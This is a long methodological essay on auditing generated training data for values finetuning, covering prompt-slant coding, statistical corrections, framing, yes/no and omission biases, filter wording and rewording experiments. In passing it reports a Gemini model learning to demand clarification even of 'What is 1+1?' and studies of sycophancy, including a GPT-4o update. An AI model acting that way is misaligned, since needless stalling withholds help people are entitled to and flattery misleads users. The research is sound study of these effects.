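A coding scheme finds only what its author thought to include. It could easily miss a pattern like the one that taught a Gemini model to ask for clarification even of "What is 1+1?". Google DeepMind's team now runs three passes over its generated data to find such patterns before training:

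1. **Scan.** A language model reads batches of conversations and lists the structures, rhetorical moves and behaviours that recur within each batch.
2. **Cluster.** The team merges the lists and drops any pattern that appeared in only one scan.
3. **Autorate.** Each remaining pattern becomes a question for an autorater, which counts matches across a larger sample. A broad threshold counts conversations in which the pattern is loosely present, and a strict one counts only unambiguous cases.

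The team used this method when a model did unexpectedly badly on a test of whether it encourages users' delusions. They found that too many responses, more than 20% of the data, opened by validating the user's feelings. More than 20% also opened with a sentence that directly accepts or rejects the user's premise. The team then retrained the model without each pattern. Generated documents about Gemini often had what the team calls a conversion arc, in which a character is frustrated with the model and then realises it was right all along.

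All of these are patterns in responses or documents, and the team hasn't reported how well the method finds slant in prompts. An auditor would run it on the prompts alone, because the responses are more uniform and could otherwise dominate the lists. In the pricing set, a scan might show that the user nearly always sets the prices and hardly ever pays them. The auditor would then add that pattern to the coding scheme as a new field.

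The method has three weaknesses. A habit present in 2% of prompts turns up about once in a batch of 50, which gives the scanning model no evidence that it recurs. A raw frequency also doesn't show that a pattern is too common, since real users may write the same way 20% of the time. And a scan of the training set can't show what is missing from it, such as hostile prompts that a filter removed. Scanning the benchmark set as well, and running every autorater on both sets, addresses the last two problems.

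### Correcting the count for coding errors

Suppose the model coder marks 30% of the prompts as leading. Some of these are false alarms, and the coder has missed others. If s is the true share, then

**observed share = s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity)**

and solving for s gives

**s = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models that grade text. If a coder with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% marks 30% of prompts as leading, the corrected share is 0.25 / 0.85, or 29.4%. In a set of 1,000 prompts, about 294 are leading, and the coder finds 265 of them. It also wrongly marks 35 of the other 706, for a total of 300.

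The correction is small here only because misses and false alarms nearly cancel. They cancel exactly when the true share is one third, and the error in the raw count grows as the true share moves away from that. With the same coder, an observed 10% is corrected to 5.9%, which means more than four in ten of the marked prompts are false alarms. An observed 60% is corrected to 64.7%, and an observed 5% to zero. Measuring rare devices therefore requires a coder with very high specificity.

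A coder that doesn't recognise side-coded authority has low sensitivity to it and will report none, however much there is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated check on customer-service transactions that caught about a fifth of the faulty patterns. It concludes that a near-zero count from a coder with low sensitivity is almost useless for estimating the true rate. When a device never turns up in the coder's results, the auditor can plant some examples and see whether the coder marks them.

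With three codes (favourable, neutral and hostile), the auditor has to estimate how often the coder gives each code to prompts that truly belong to each group. These rates give three equations like the one above, which the auditor solves together to find the three true shares.

The auditor also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, using a calibration set of prompts that people have coded too. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten prompts of each kind, then dividing the remaining human labels between the two kinds in the way that reduces the uncertainty most. In the example, this would split 200 calibration prompts into about 127 that aren't leading and 73 that are. That is barely better than an even split, because this coder is accurate on both kinds.

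Comparisons between prompt sets are easier to get wrong than single counts. Suppose 30% of generator A's prompts are leading and 25% of generator B's. The coder's specificity is 95% on both, but A's leading prompts are subtler, so its sensitivity is 70% on A's prompts and 95% on B's. It marks 24.5% of A's prompts and 27.5% of B's as leading, which reverses the true order. If the auditor then corrects both counts with a single sensitivity of 90%, the results are 22.9% and 26.5%, which widens the gap in the wrong direction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data, where a shared correction for two models' answers to test questions confidently ranked the better model below the worse one. A mismatch causes a larger error when the coder is weak, because the correction divides it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is smaller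 for a weak coder. Two generators therefore need separate calibration sets, as do a training set and its benchmark.

### Why 5,000 prompts can count as 850

Generators usually work through a list of domains. The pipeline of Liu, Bhatia and colleagues has 5,000 prompts per value across 100 domains, or about 50 per domain. Prompts from one domain tend to resemble each other. If the generator frames rural internet access as a hardship, it will probably do so in many of those 50 prompts. Another prompt from that domain therefore adds less information than one from a new domain.

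Let ρ be the correlation between the codes of two prompts from the same domain, and let each code have variance v. The variance of the total for 50 independent prompts would be 50v. Correlated prompts add ρv for each of the 50 × 49 ordered pairs, which makes the variance 50v × (1 + 49ρ). The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size:

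**effective sample size = number of prompts / (1 + (prompts per domain − 1) × ρ)**

With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, and 5,000 prompts carry as much information as about 850 independent ones. The correlation of 0.1 is assumed, but it is not extreme. If 30% of prompts are leading overall, a correlation of 0.1 means the share in a typical domain differs from 30% by about 14 points.

Writing more prompts in the same 100 domains barely helps. Fifty thousand would be equivalent to about 980 independent prompts, and no number would be equivalent to more than 1,000. Spreading the original 5,000 prompts over 1,000 domains would make them equivalent to about 3,570.

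The discount applies to conclusions about the generator, such as how often it would write leading prompts if the developer ran it again with new domains. If an auditor has coded every prompt and only wants the share of leading prompts in this set, there is no sampling error, but the coder's errors can still distort the result.

The 29.4% figure has a margin of error of 1.3 points either way if the 5,000 prompts are treated as independent and the coder as perfect. Allowing for correlation between prompts in the same domain raises the margin to 3.1 points. Also correcting for the coder's errors, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from 100 human-coded prompts with the framing and 100 without it, raises the margin to about 5.5 points.

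An auditor can also estimate this margin by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did so for a model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction. For a prompt set, the auditor would draw whole domains instead of papers. The researchers had to assume that the model's error rates also held for pairs of human reviews, which their calibration set didn't include. An auditor whose calibration prompts come from only a few domains likewise has to assume that the error rates hold in the others.

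### What is known about generators' habits

Nobody appears to have published a count of leading prompts in a values-finetuning set, or compared such a set with real users' prompts on the same questions. The existing evidence comes from other kinds of generated text.

In the closest case, Zhang and colleagues generated queries by giving pairs of values to three models (Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3). The first drafts were often framed fairly neutrally, which is somewhat reassuring, and the researchers had the models rewrite them to favour one side. But they don't report how many drafts were neutral, and naming two values is an even-handed instruction. A pipeline that asks for situations in which a single value matters does less to encourage neutral framings. The three models also differed in style and in the topics they tended to produce, so auditing one generator tells us little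 about another.

Topics can be skewed even when the wording is fair. In early trials, Chalkidis found that Claude wrote mostly about the United States, so he added an instruction to draw on a wider range of countries.

Equal numbers on each side don't guarantee balance either. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, an early study of generated test questions, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) had a model write 5,000 statements that a person with some trait would agree with and 5,000 that the person would reject. A second model scored how well each statement fitted its label, and the researchers kept up to 500 of the best on each side. Human reviewers found 95.5% of the labels correct. The reviewers also noticed that most statements expressed strong versions of the trait, and that statements with some labels were more varied than those with others. Selecting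 the clearest cases probably favours blunt statements. A prompt set with 500 mild favourable prompts and 500 furious hostile ones would also be balanced only in number, so the coding scheme has a field for strength.

Models also tend to write agreeable people. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared real users' messages with messages from models playing users. The models were more polite and hedged more, while real users were more direct and more emotional, especially about failed services and deliveries.

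Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, had six models write about a million descriptions of Americans, some with only a few invented details and others with a full life story. The more the models wrote, the more positive the descriptions became, and the further left the simulated people voted. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the fullest descriptions and simulated the votes, the Democrats won every state in the 2024 election. Simulated voters described only by census data came closest to the real results, so much of the shift came from the invented details. A pipeline that invents a user before writing the user's message could have the same slant.

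Even a small edit can add an assumption. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), participants compared survey questions with a model's revisions and found the revision clearer in four of five pairs, but one objected that the phrase "in-depth" had biased a question.

If these habits carry over to training prompts, the pricing set will have too few angry customers and too few people who resent paying for someone else's discount. Both groups would be underrepresented because they are disagreeable, but only the second is hostile to equity. Whether this creates a bias depends on how common each group is among real users and how differently the model responds to them.

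## Testing how far the responses move with the framing

A surplus of prompts with one slant skews the training data only if the models in the pipeline react to that slant. The model that writes the responses may answer favourable and hostile prompts differently, or the filter may keep more examples of one kind. A developer can test for both before training.

### A matched-framing test

For the pricing question, the test could run like this:

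1. Write each question three ways: leaning toward equity, neutral, and leaning equally far against equity. Keep the facts, the length and the kind of request the same.
2. Put each version to the response writer in a fresh conversation, with the specification and settings that the pipeline uses, and sample several answers.
3. Show a second model each answer beside the neutral version of the question. Have it record what the answer recommends, on the scale from −1 (against equity) to +1 (for it).
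4. Average the scores for each framing. These averages are the mean leans that the data-tilt formula needs.
5. Run the pipeline's filter on the same answers and record what share it keeps under each framing.

Two numbers summarise the leans. Half the difference between the favourable and hostile leans measures how far the answers follow the slant. The midpoint of those two leans, minus the neutral lean, shows whether both kinds of slanted prompt push the answers the same way. In Chalkidis's immigration results, where only the pro-immigration framing moved the answers much, the first number is 0.37 and the second is −0.39 (negative scores favour more immigration). An equal mix of the two slants would still have produced answers more favourable to immigration than neutral prompts did, which a test without the neutral version could not have shown.

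The test also needs a control, because a model may react just as much to changes that shouldn't matter. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, an early study of survey effects in language models, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered Pew Research survey questions in five ways known to change people's answers, including the forbid/allow switch. As a control, they made other versions with typos or scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers. Nine models, mostly from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, answered each question 50 times.

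No model reproduced all five human patterns, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to some misspellings. Chat models trained with human feedback reacted less than their base models to the wording changes, but usually more to the misspellings. These models are now old, but the misspelling control is still worth copying. If scrambling a few letters moves the lean by 0.1, a 0.1 shift from a slanted prompt isn't evidence that the model is responding to the slant in particular.

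### The pull toward "yes" or "no"

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* concludes that models questioned in English tend to answer "no" whatever it means, whereas people tend to agree with statements. Five models answered 3,394 questions about legal texts. When the question changed from a choice such as "Valid" or "Void" to "Is this clause valid?", answers equivalent to "void" rose by between 31% and 203%. Another version asked whether the models disagreed that the clause was valid, so that "no" meant it was valid. Four of the five still said "no" more often than they had chosen "void" in the neutral version. The study found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

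The published counts can also be used to calculate the acquiescence estimator from survey research, which leaves out the neutral version. GPT-4o said "yes" to 41.8% of the "agree" versions and 56.5% of the "disagree" versions, which gives a lean toward "no" of about one percentage point. For the other four models, the same calculation gives a lean toward "yes" of 10 to 15 points.

The two comparisons conflict because they use different baselines. The neutral question listed the "valid" type of answer first. If models prefer first options, they would have chosen that answer too often there, making every yes/no version seem to push them toward "no". The models may also have missed the "dis" in "disagree" and answered the same question twice. The counts can't show which explanation is right.

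Other studies also disagree about the direction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared four chat models with people on moral dilemmas, using pairs of questions in which "yes" to one meant the same decision as "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned toward "no". On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, switching between the two wordings changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. But when Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models logic questions with known answers, some leaned strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no". Accuracy differed by up to 64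 points between questions that meant the same thing but used different forms of negation.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, offers the best explanation so far. Suppose a prompt asks "Do you approve of the rural discount? Answer Yes or No." A model that rejects the discount also writes the word "no" and picks the option printed last, so the answer alone can't show whether the model was responding to the discount, the word or the position. Huang varied these separately by asking about opposing as well as approving and by reversing the order of the options. Huang then replaced the words with the letters A and B and varied which letter meant "yes". Any preference that remains after these changes is for affirming whatever the question proposes. The experiment used 20 moral dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, for 1.35 million trials.

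Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias in the yes/no format, at −0.91 on a scale where −1 is the strongest possible pull toward "no". Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" itself and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. When it answered with letters instead, it had no clear preference for affirming or denying. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08 in the yes/no format, but with letters it had a pull of +0.42 toward affirming, the largest of any model. In the yes/no format, a pull toward the word "no" may have cancelled this pull toward affirming.

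Studies that use different words, orders and labels can find opposite biases even in the same model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral choices.

Most training prompts don't ask for a one-word answer, so these results matter less for the response writer. Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words and had a separate model record each decision. About 97.5% of 23,035 responses made a clear choice, and two families of judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored. The recorded decisions correlated well with the models' own ratings of the options (median 0.87). Free text removes the influence of answer words and labels, but not the slant of the prompt. Answer words and labels can affect the filter more, because it often answers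 "yes" or "no".

### Why easy questions hide the effect

Huang found that a bias was largest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided, and nearly vanished where it had a firm view. A simple formula describes this. Let θ be the model's position on a question, from −1 to +1, let m be how far the framing pushes it, and let s be how gradually its answers change as its position changes. The chance that it endorses the option is then

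**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))**

with a plus sign for the framing that favours the option and a minus sign for the one that opposes it. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. A model with no view (θ = 0) endorses the option 73% of the time under one framing and 27% under the other, a gap of 46 points. A model that strongly favours the option (θ = 0.8) endorses it 99% and 95% of the time, a gap of 4 points. The framing pushes equally hard in both cases.

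A developer who tests the response writer on easy questions could therefore conclude that framing has no effect and then train on contested ones, so the test should draw its questions from the training set. Tjuatja and colleagues did find that models were no more likely to change their answers when less certain, but they measured certainty by how much a model's answers to the same multiple-choice question varied. Huang measured each model's position separately, with ratings, so the answer format was less likely to distort the measurement.

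### When doing nothing favours one side

Omission bias is a tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. It can tilt a training set even when no prompt contains a loaded word. Compare two invented prompts:

- "You haven't set up a discount for rural customers. Will you introduce one?"
- "A discount for rural customers starts tomorrow unless you cancel it. Will you cancel it?"

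The possible outcomes are the same, but doing nothing means no discount in the first case and a discount in the second. A model that answers "no" to both has favoured inaction rather than either outcome.

Lee, Song and colleagues (*OMIT the Action*, 2026) wrote 218 pairs of this kind and tested them on eight models, then on five more. The table gives the percentages for six of the models. The last column is the first percentage minus the second, which is how many more points of support an outcome gets when it is the default than when someone has to act to bring it about. Consistent answers add equally to both percentages, so they cancel out.

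| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times | Shift toward the default (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 | +54.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 | +42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 | +17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 | −16.4 |

Suppose a generator always presents the rural discount as something the user would have to introduce. Answers written by a model like GPT-4o mini would lean against equity, while those written by one like Gemini 2.0 Flash would lean toward it. A coder would mark all of these prompts neutral, so the coding scheme needs another field that records what happens if the user does nothing.

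The figures for GPT-4o are hard to reconcile with those of Cheung and colleagues, whose four models included it. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models strongly preferred inaction in moral dilemmas. According to 404 Media, in questions about helping others, the four models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

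Differences in the scenarios probably explain some of the conflict. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which five model personas, each following a different moral philosophy, disagreed about the right outcome. This selection raised the average rate of answering "no" to both from about 17% to 30%, so the levels in the table are probably higher than they would be for ordinary prompts.

In the OMIT pairs, "no" always means doing nothing, so a model that favors the word "no" will appear to have an omission bias. Given what Huang found, this may explain part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's result. The remedy is to add versions such as "Do you stay?", in which "yes" means leaving things as they are.

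In OMIT, only some kinds of reasoning before answering reduced omission bias. When the researchers told the eight original models to think step by step, the average rate of "no" to both fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, but "yes" to both rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. This left the average shift toward the default close to zero, although the models still contradicted themselves on 28% of the pairs. Telling models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the rate of "no" to both to 40.4%, and telling them to imagine the reversed default raised it to 56.7%. The researchers suggest that models which commit to inaction early then rationalise it. A developer who adds reasoning to the response writer should therefore repeat the matched-framing test and check contradictions as well as averages.

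### When the user already has a view

Many leading prompts reveal what the user thinks. Sycophancy, a tendency to give users the answer they seem to want, became a practical concern for developers in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o conspicuously sycophantic. OpenAI later documented a change to its training objective.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured how 106 models react to such cues. The models could answer only "yes" or "no" to questions about 20 personal decisions between two defensible options, such as coffee or tea. Parikh asked about both options in every pair, so a model's own preference between them cancels out. Each test compared a neutral question with a version that stated the claim and added "right?" or "maybe?". The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers for three forms of the neutral question.

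| Neutral question | Neutral | With "right?" | With "maybe?" | Effect of "right?" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the better choice? | 48 | 41 | 68 | −7.1 |
| The same, with both options named | 31 | 29 | 59 | −1.4 |
| Should I go with this one? | 71 | 54 | 75 | −17.0 |

The word "right?" usually made models agree less, which is the opposite of simple sycophancy. But they had not learned to discount the user's opinion in general. When the user said "I've settled on" an option and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average and rose in 105 of the 106 models.

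In the pricing case, a model might therefore answer in favour of equity when the prompt is "We should drop the cheap rural plans, right?" and against it when the prompt is "I've decided to drop the cheap rural plans. Is that the better choice?" A coder would mark both prompts hostile. If the first kind is common, the average lean under hostile framing could even be positive, and a surplus of hostile prompts would then tilt the data toward equity. The auditor can use the coding scheme's fields for strength and form to estimate a separate lean for each kind.

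Among models released in 2025 alone, the effect of "right?" on the first neutral question ranged from −19 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to +21 for DeepSeek V3.2. Within most model families, newer releases resisted the tag more than older ones did.

The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the neutral question. When that question was "Should I go with this one?", 81 of the 106 models agreed significantly less after "right?" and none agreed significantly more. When it named both options, 14 agreed less and 12 agreed more. The more "yes" answers the neutral question draws, the more room agreement has to fall and the less it has to rise. Comparing two slanted versions directly is safer. "Maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model, whichever neutral question Parikh used.

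Parikh's design doesn't distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose, so a drop in agreement doesn't mean the model would argue for the other option. In a full-length training response, the model might weigh both sides of a question it had answered with a one-word "no".

These reactions seem to come largely from post-training. Parikh tested checkpoints from four open training pipelines and found no difference between responses to "maybe?" and "right?" in any base model, but a clear difference in all four after post-training. Dolan describes a similar comparison by Cheung and colleagues, in which the chat version of Llama 3.1 had strong omission and yes-no biases and the pretrained version did not. Neither study shows whether the framing of the training prompts caused these reactions.

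### What the filter keeps

A filter's judgments can depend on the wording of its instructions as well as on the prompts it reviews. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge the same material under opposite questions, such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?", and counted how often the two answers contradicted each other. The average contradiction rate across four tasks ranged from 5.7% for GPT-5-mini to 66.3% for the smallest Llama model.

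A model could be consistent on one task and inconsistent on another. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4.3% of grammar judgments and 70.9% of toxicity judgments. Llama models leaned toward agreeing and OpenAI models toward rejecting, compared with the average of all 14 models. Because these scores are relative, they can't show whether a model agrees too often.

Nobody appears to have tested whether such a bias makes a data filter keep one framing more often than another, but it's easy to see how this could happen. Suppose 250 favourable prompts have drawn answers that clearly uphold equity (θ = 0.8), and 250 hostile prompts have drawn borderline answers (θ = 0). The judge leans toward "yes", with m and s again at 0.2. The developer could ask either of two questions:

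| Filter's question | Keeps the pair if | Favourable kept | Hostile kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this response uphold equity?" | Yes | 248 | 183 |
| "Does this response fail to uphold equity?" | No | 238 | 67 |

Filtering with the second question removes nearly two thirds of the hostile prompts that pass the first, but hardly any of the favourable ones. The judge's bias is the same for every example, but it mainly changes verdicts on borderline answers, which here come mostly from one framing. Asking both questions and comparing the results would reveal the problem.

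The slant of the user's prompt may also affect the judge's verdict. To test this, the developer can take one response that would suit all three versions of a question, pair it with each version, and compare the pass rates. Any difference must come from the prompt's effect on the judge. If the rates are equal but the filter still keeps fewer hostile examples in the pipeline, the responses to hostile prompts must differ from the others. The judge may then be grading correctly, although the training set loses hostile prompts.

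### Testing the models in use

Surveys of people can suggest which framings to test, but they can't establish how much a framing will change a model's responses, or even in which direction. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* against using models in place of human participants at all. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report a partial counterexample in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but on tasks about beliefs the advanced models often gave rational answers where people are biased. A developer who assumed that the 45-point gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" held for a response writer would still be guessing.

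Results for one model can't be assumed to hold for its next version, or even for the same version at different settings. In Huang's experiment, reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall yes-no bias 0.70 closer to zero. But models don't always reason when asked to. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls. The developer should therefore record the model version, the date, the settings and how much reasoning the model did, and repeat the test when any of these changes.

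Adding questions usually helps more than sampling more answers to each one. Huang's main analysis covers only 18 dilemmas, so its margins of error reflect 18 cases despite more than a million trials. Suppose the difference between the favourable and hostile leans has a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions. With 18 questions, the average difference has a margin of error of about ±0.23, however many answers the developer samples. With 400 questions, it falls to about ±0.05.

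## How rewording the training text changes what is learned

If the response writer's answers stay the same when the slant of the prompt changes, it passes the matched-framing test and the data tilt is zero. Framing could still affect the trained model, which learns from each response together with the prompt before it. A developer could test this by training copies of one model on the same responses with differently worded text before them. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, posted August 2025, revised October 2026) comes closest to this test.

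### Training a model to rate one value low

The experiment uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include Security, Self-direction (choosing one's own goals), Benevolence (care for the people close to you), Universalism (fairness, tolerance and concern for nature) and Conformity (obeying rules and being polite). The researchers asked three small open models, Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to rate statements of each value from 1 to 6. They then finetuned a separate copy of each model for each value. In each copy's training data, they set the ratings for statements of the target value to 1 and kept the model's original ratings for the other values.

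An unnamed language model generated the training text, which consisted of statements to rate rather than questions from users. The model was told to write ten first-person statements at a time, each describing a specific action, habit or decision in everyday life.

The copies' new ratings carried over to statements that were not in their training data. The average rating of the target value fell by 2.26 points for Falcon, 2.39 for Llama and 2.57 for Qwen, while ratings of the other values changed by 0.56 points or less on average.

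Nie and colleagues then tested whether the change extended to moral judgments. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a couple had borrowed an infant car seat from friends, workers threw it out after a flood, and the friends now want it back. For each post, they used GPT-4o to identify the value most at stake and the verdicts to expect from someone with a high standard for that value and from someone with a low standard. The possible verdicts were that the poster was in the wrong, that the poster wasn't, and a neutral one.

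### How the score works

The researchers call their score Probability Gain. It compares the probabilities that the trained copy and a baseline model give to the three verdicts:

**gain = change in low-standard verdict − change in high-standard verdict + ½ × change in remaining verdict**

Suppose training raises the probability of the low-standard verdict from 30% to 35%, lowers the high-standard one from 50% to 40%, and raises the remaining one from 20% to 25%. The gain is 5 + 10 + 2.5, or 17.5 points. A positive gain means the copy now judges more like someone who cares little about the value, which was the aim of the training.

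A complete switch from the high-standard verdict to the low-standard one would score 200, so a gain of 4 can come from moving only 2% of the probability. The remaining verdict gets half credit, although the midpoint between −1 and +1 is 0, so a model's score also rises if it merely becomes more likely to give that verdict and equally less likely to give each of the other two. The remaining verdict isn't always a compromise either, because GPT-4o could name the neutral verdict as the high-standard or low-standard one.

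The average gain was 5.02 for Falcon, 10.54 for Llama and 18.33 for Qwen. More than half of Qwen's average came from one value, Security, which gained 60.66. Training with DPO on the same amount of data produced lower averages of 1.15 for Falcon, −3.48 for Llama and 0.33 for Qwen.

Five of the ten values had significant positive gains in all three models. Conformity had negative gains in all three (−3.58, −2.39 and −3.04), although the copies had learned to rate Conformity statements low. A developer who tested those copies only on more survey statements would have concluded that the training worked.

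The scoring accounts for some of this failure. The researchers also calculated the gains with no credit for the remaining verdict, which raises Falcon's result on Conformity from −3.58 to +1.69. The 5.27-point difference is half the change in the remaining verdict's probability, so that probability fell by about 10.5 points. About 6 of those points went to the low-standard verdict and 4 to the high-standard one. Conformity still transferred poorly on this stricter score. Llama scored −2.70 and Qwen −0.60, and Falcon's +1.69 is well below its average of 6.13.

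### Rewriting the statements

The researchers suspected the wording, so they made one list of action words, such as "choose", "pursue" and "improve", and another of constraint words, such as "follow", "obey" and "respect". Of the 55 Conformity statements, 74.5% contained a constraint word and 20% contained an action word. In the groups of Schwartz's values that don't include Conformity, at least half of the statements contained an action word and fewer than 19% contained a constraint word. The generator used the same template throughout, so its wording varied with the value each statement described.

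These counts partly measure the topic. The study defines Conformity as being compliant, self-disciplined and polite, behaving properly and honouring elders. The list of constraint words includes "compliant", "self-disciplined", "polite", "properly" and "elders", so almost any statement about politeness will count as constraint wording, however active the speaker is.

In the next experiment, which doesn't depend on the counts, GPT-4o rewrote the Conformity statements to describe something the speaker actively does. It made active statements about Self-direction, Benevolence and Universalism more static. For example, "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies" became "Clear personal goals in education are important for maintaining motivation in my studies." The researchers then trained new copies on the rewritten statements. The answer for the target value was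 still a 1, whereas experiments that vary the mix of opinions in a training set change the answers. The table shows the gains before and after the rewrite.

| Value | New wording | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Active | −3.58 → +3.55 | −2.39 → +2.81 | −3.04 → +2.03 |
| Benevolence | Static | +3.48 → −0.57 | +9.04 → +1.32 | +13.98 → +10.36 |
| Universalism | Static | +3.62 → −0.22 | +8.17 → +2.16 | +14.55 → −11.76 |

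The gains for Self-direction also fell in all three models, with Qwen's dropping from 8.72 to 0.33. Every change went in the direction the researchers had predicted, and only Qwen's improvement on Conformity (p = 0.016) missed their strict significance threshold of 0.005.

The most striking result is Qwen's on Universalism. Training the model to rate Universalism low made its verdicts more like those of a person who cares little about it when the original statements were used, but more like those of a person who cares a lot when the static statements were used. The researchers don't explain the reversal. In the terms used earlier, the push in the data stayed the same and the transfer factor changed sign.

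The data-tilt formula would miss an effect like this. Suppose one user writes, "Fair prices for rural families matter to me. What should we charge?" and another writes, "I cut the rural rates last year so families could stay online. What should we charge now?" A coder would mark both prompts as favourable to equity, and a response writer might give both users the same advice. If active wording has a similar effect in user prompts, a model could still learn more about equity from the second. An auditor could record the difference by adding a field for whether the user describes acting on a value or only holding it.

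### Whether the wording or the meaning changed

The rewrite of Conformity may have changed the value. GPT-4o had instructions to keep the same Schwartz value but to prefer concrete behaviour over "restraint, deference, compliance", which make up much of Conformity. A statement about following a charity's protocols could turn into one about organising volunteers well, and someone can value good organisation without valuing obedience. The same problem arose with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". People who didn't know the intended value could check for this problem by naming the value each rewritten statement expresses.

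The rewrites in the other direction are better evidence about framing because their instructions were stricter. GPT-4o was not allowed to broaden, narrow or replace a statement's original target, setting or beneficiary. The rewrites still lost some meaning. In the education example, the speaker no longer sets the goals, and choosing one's own goals is central to Self-direction.

The researchers describe these rewrites as replacing action wording with constraint wording, but the instructions asked for phrases like "X is important to me", which express no constraint. Nobody tested adding "obey" or "follow" to the Benevolence statements. The results therefore fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that the models learned more from statements about doing something than from statements about valuing something.

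Chance might explain part of the rise for Conformity. The researchers chose which values' training text to rewrite after seeing the first results, and a value with an unusually low score will tend to score higher on a second attempt. Chance does not explain the falls in Benevolence and Universalism well. Their original gains were below the average in all three models, so chance alone would more likely have raised them.

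GPT-4o both rewrote the statements and labelled the Reddit posts, so how it interpreted Conformity affected both the training text and the test. People who checked the labels found them generally reasonable. But the researchers noticed that the original statements about conformity between people dealt with behavior like saying please and smiling at strangers, while GPT-4o had applied that label to posts about boundaries and difficult relationships. If its rewrites brought the statements closer to such conflicts, some of the improvement came from the change in content.

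A test with text-adventure games also suggests that content matters. The games reward players for completing goals, and for all three models, copies trained to rate Achievement low scored fewer points. Training against Power had mixed effects. The Power statements were mostly about legitimate influence, wealth and reputation, while the games record power-seeking and the harm it causes.

The published scores without half credit cover only the original statements. This matters because if the rewrite only stopped Falcon from abandoning the third verdict, that alone would have raised its Conformity gain by about 5 of the 7 points. The significance tests compare results across Reddit posts, so they also can't show how much the gains would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

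The setting also differs from ordinary values finetuning because each response is a single number, so the model can learn about the value only from the statement. Ordinary training responses include reasons, so the prompt's wording probably has less influence there. None of the statements is an instruction to behave in the way the training rewards, and such instructions may have different effects. The test recorded only the probabilities of three verdicts, and a model that changes its verdict might not change the advice it writes.

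Developers also usually want to strengthen values, but the rewriting experiment only weakened them. When Nie and colleagues trained copies of the models to rate a value 6, the average shift in the intended direction was 0.61 for Falcon, 3.61 for Llama and 2.11 for Qwen, much less than when they trained for a 1. The models already rated most values highly, so their ratings had little room to rise. It is still unknown whether active wording would help strengthen a value.

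### When a style and a value appear together

A generator may also write differently for each side of a question. Suppose every customer who wants cheaper rural plans writes informally, every manager who wants to keep prices up writes formally, and the responses always side with the customer. A model trained on these examples could learn to favour equity or to side with whoever writes informally, because the examples fit both lessons equally well.

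*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models predict a user's choices from the user's values or from superficial traits of the options. Each model read a list of choices made by one user. For example, the user might always pick an AI tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that is fair and uses informal language. The model then predicted whether the user would pick a harm-avoiding tool that uses informal language or a fair one that uses formal language. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the superficial trait.

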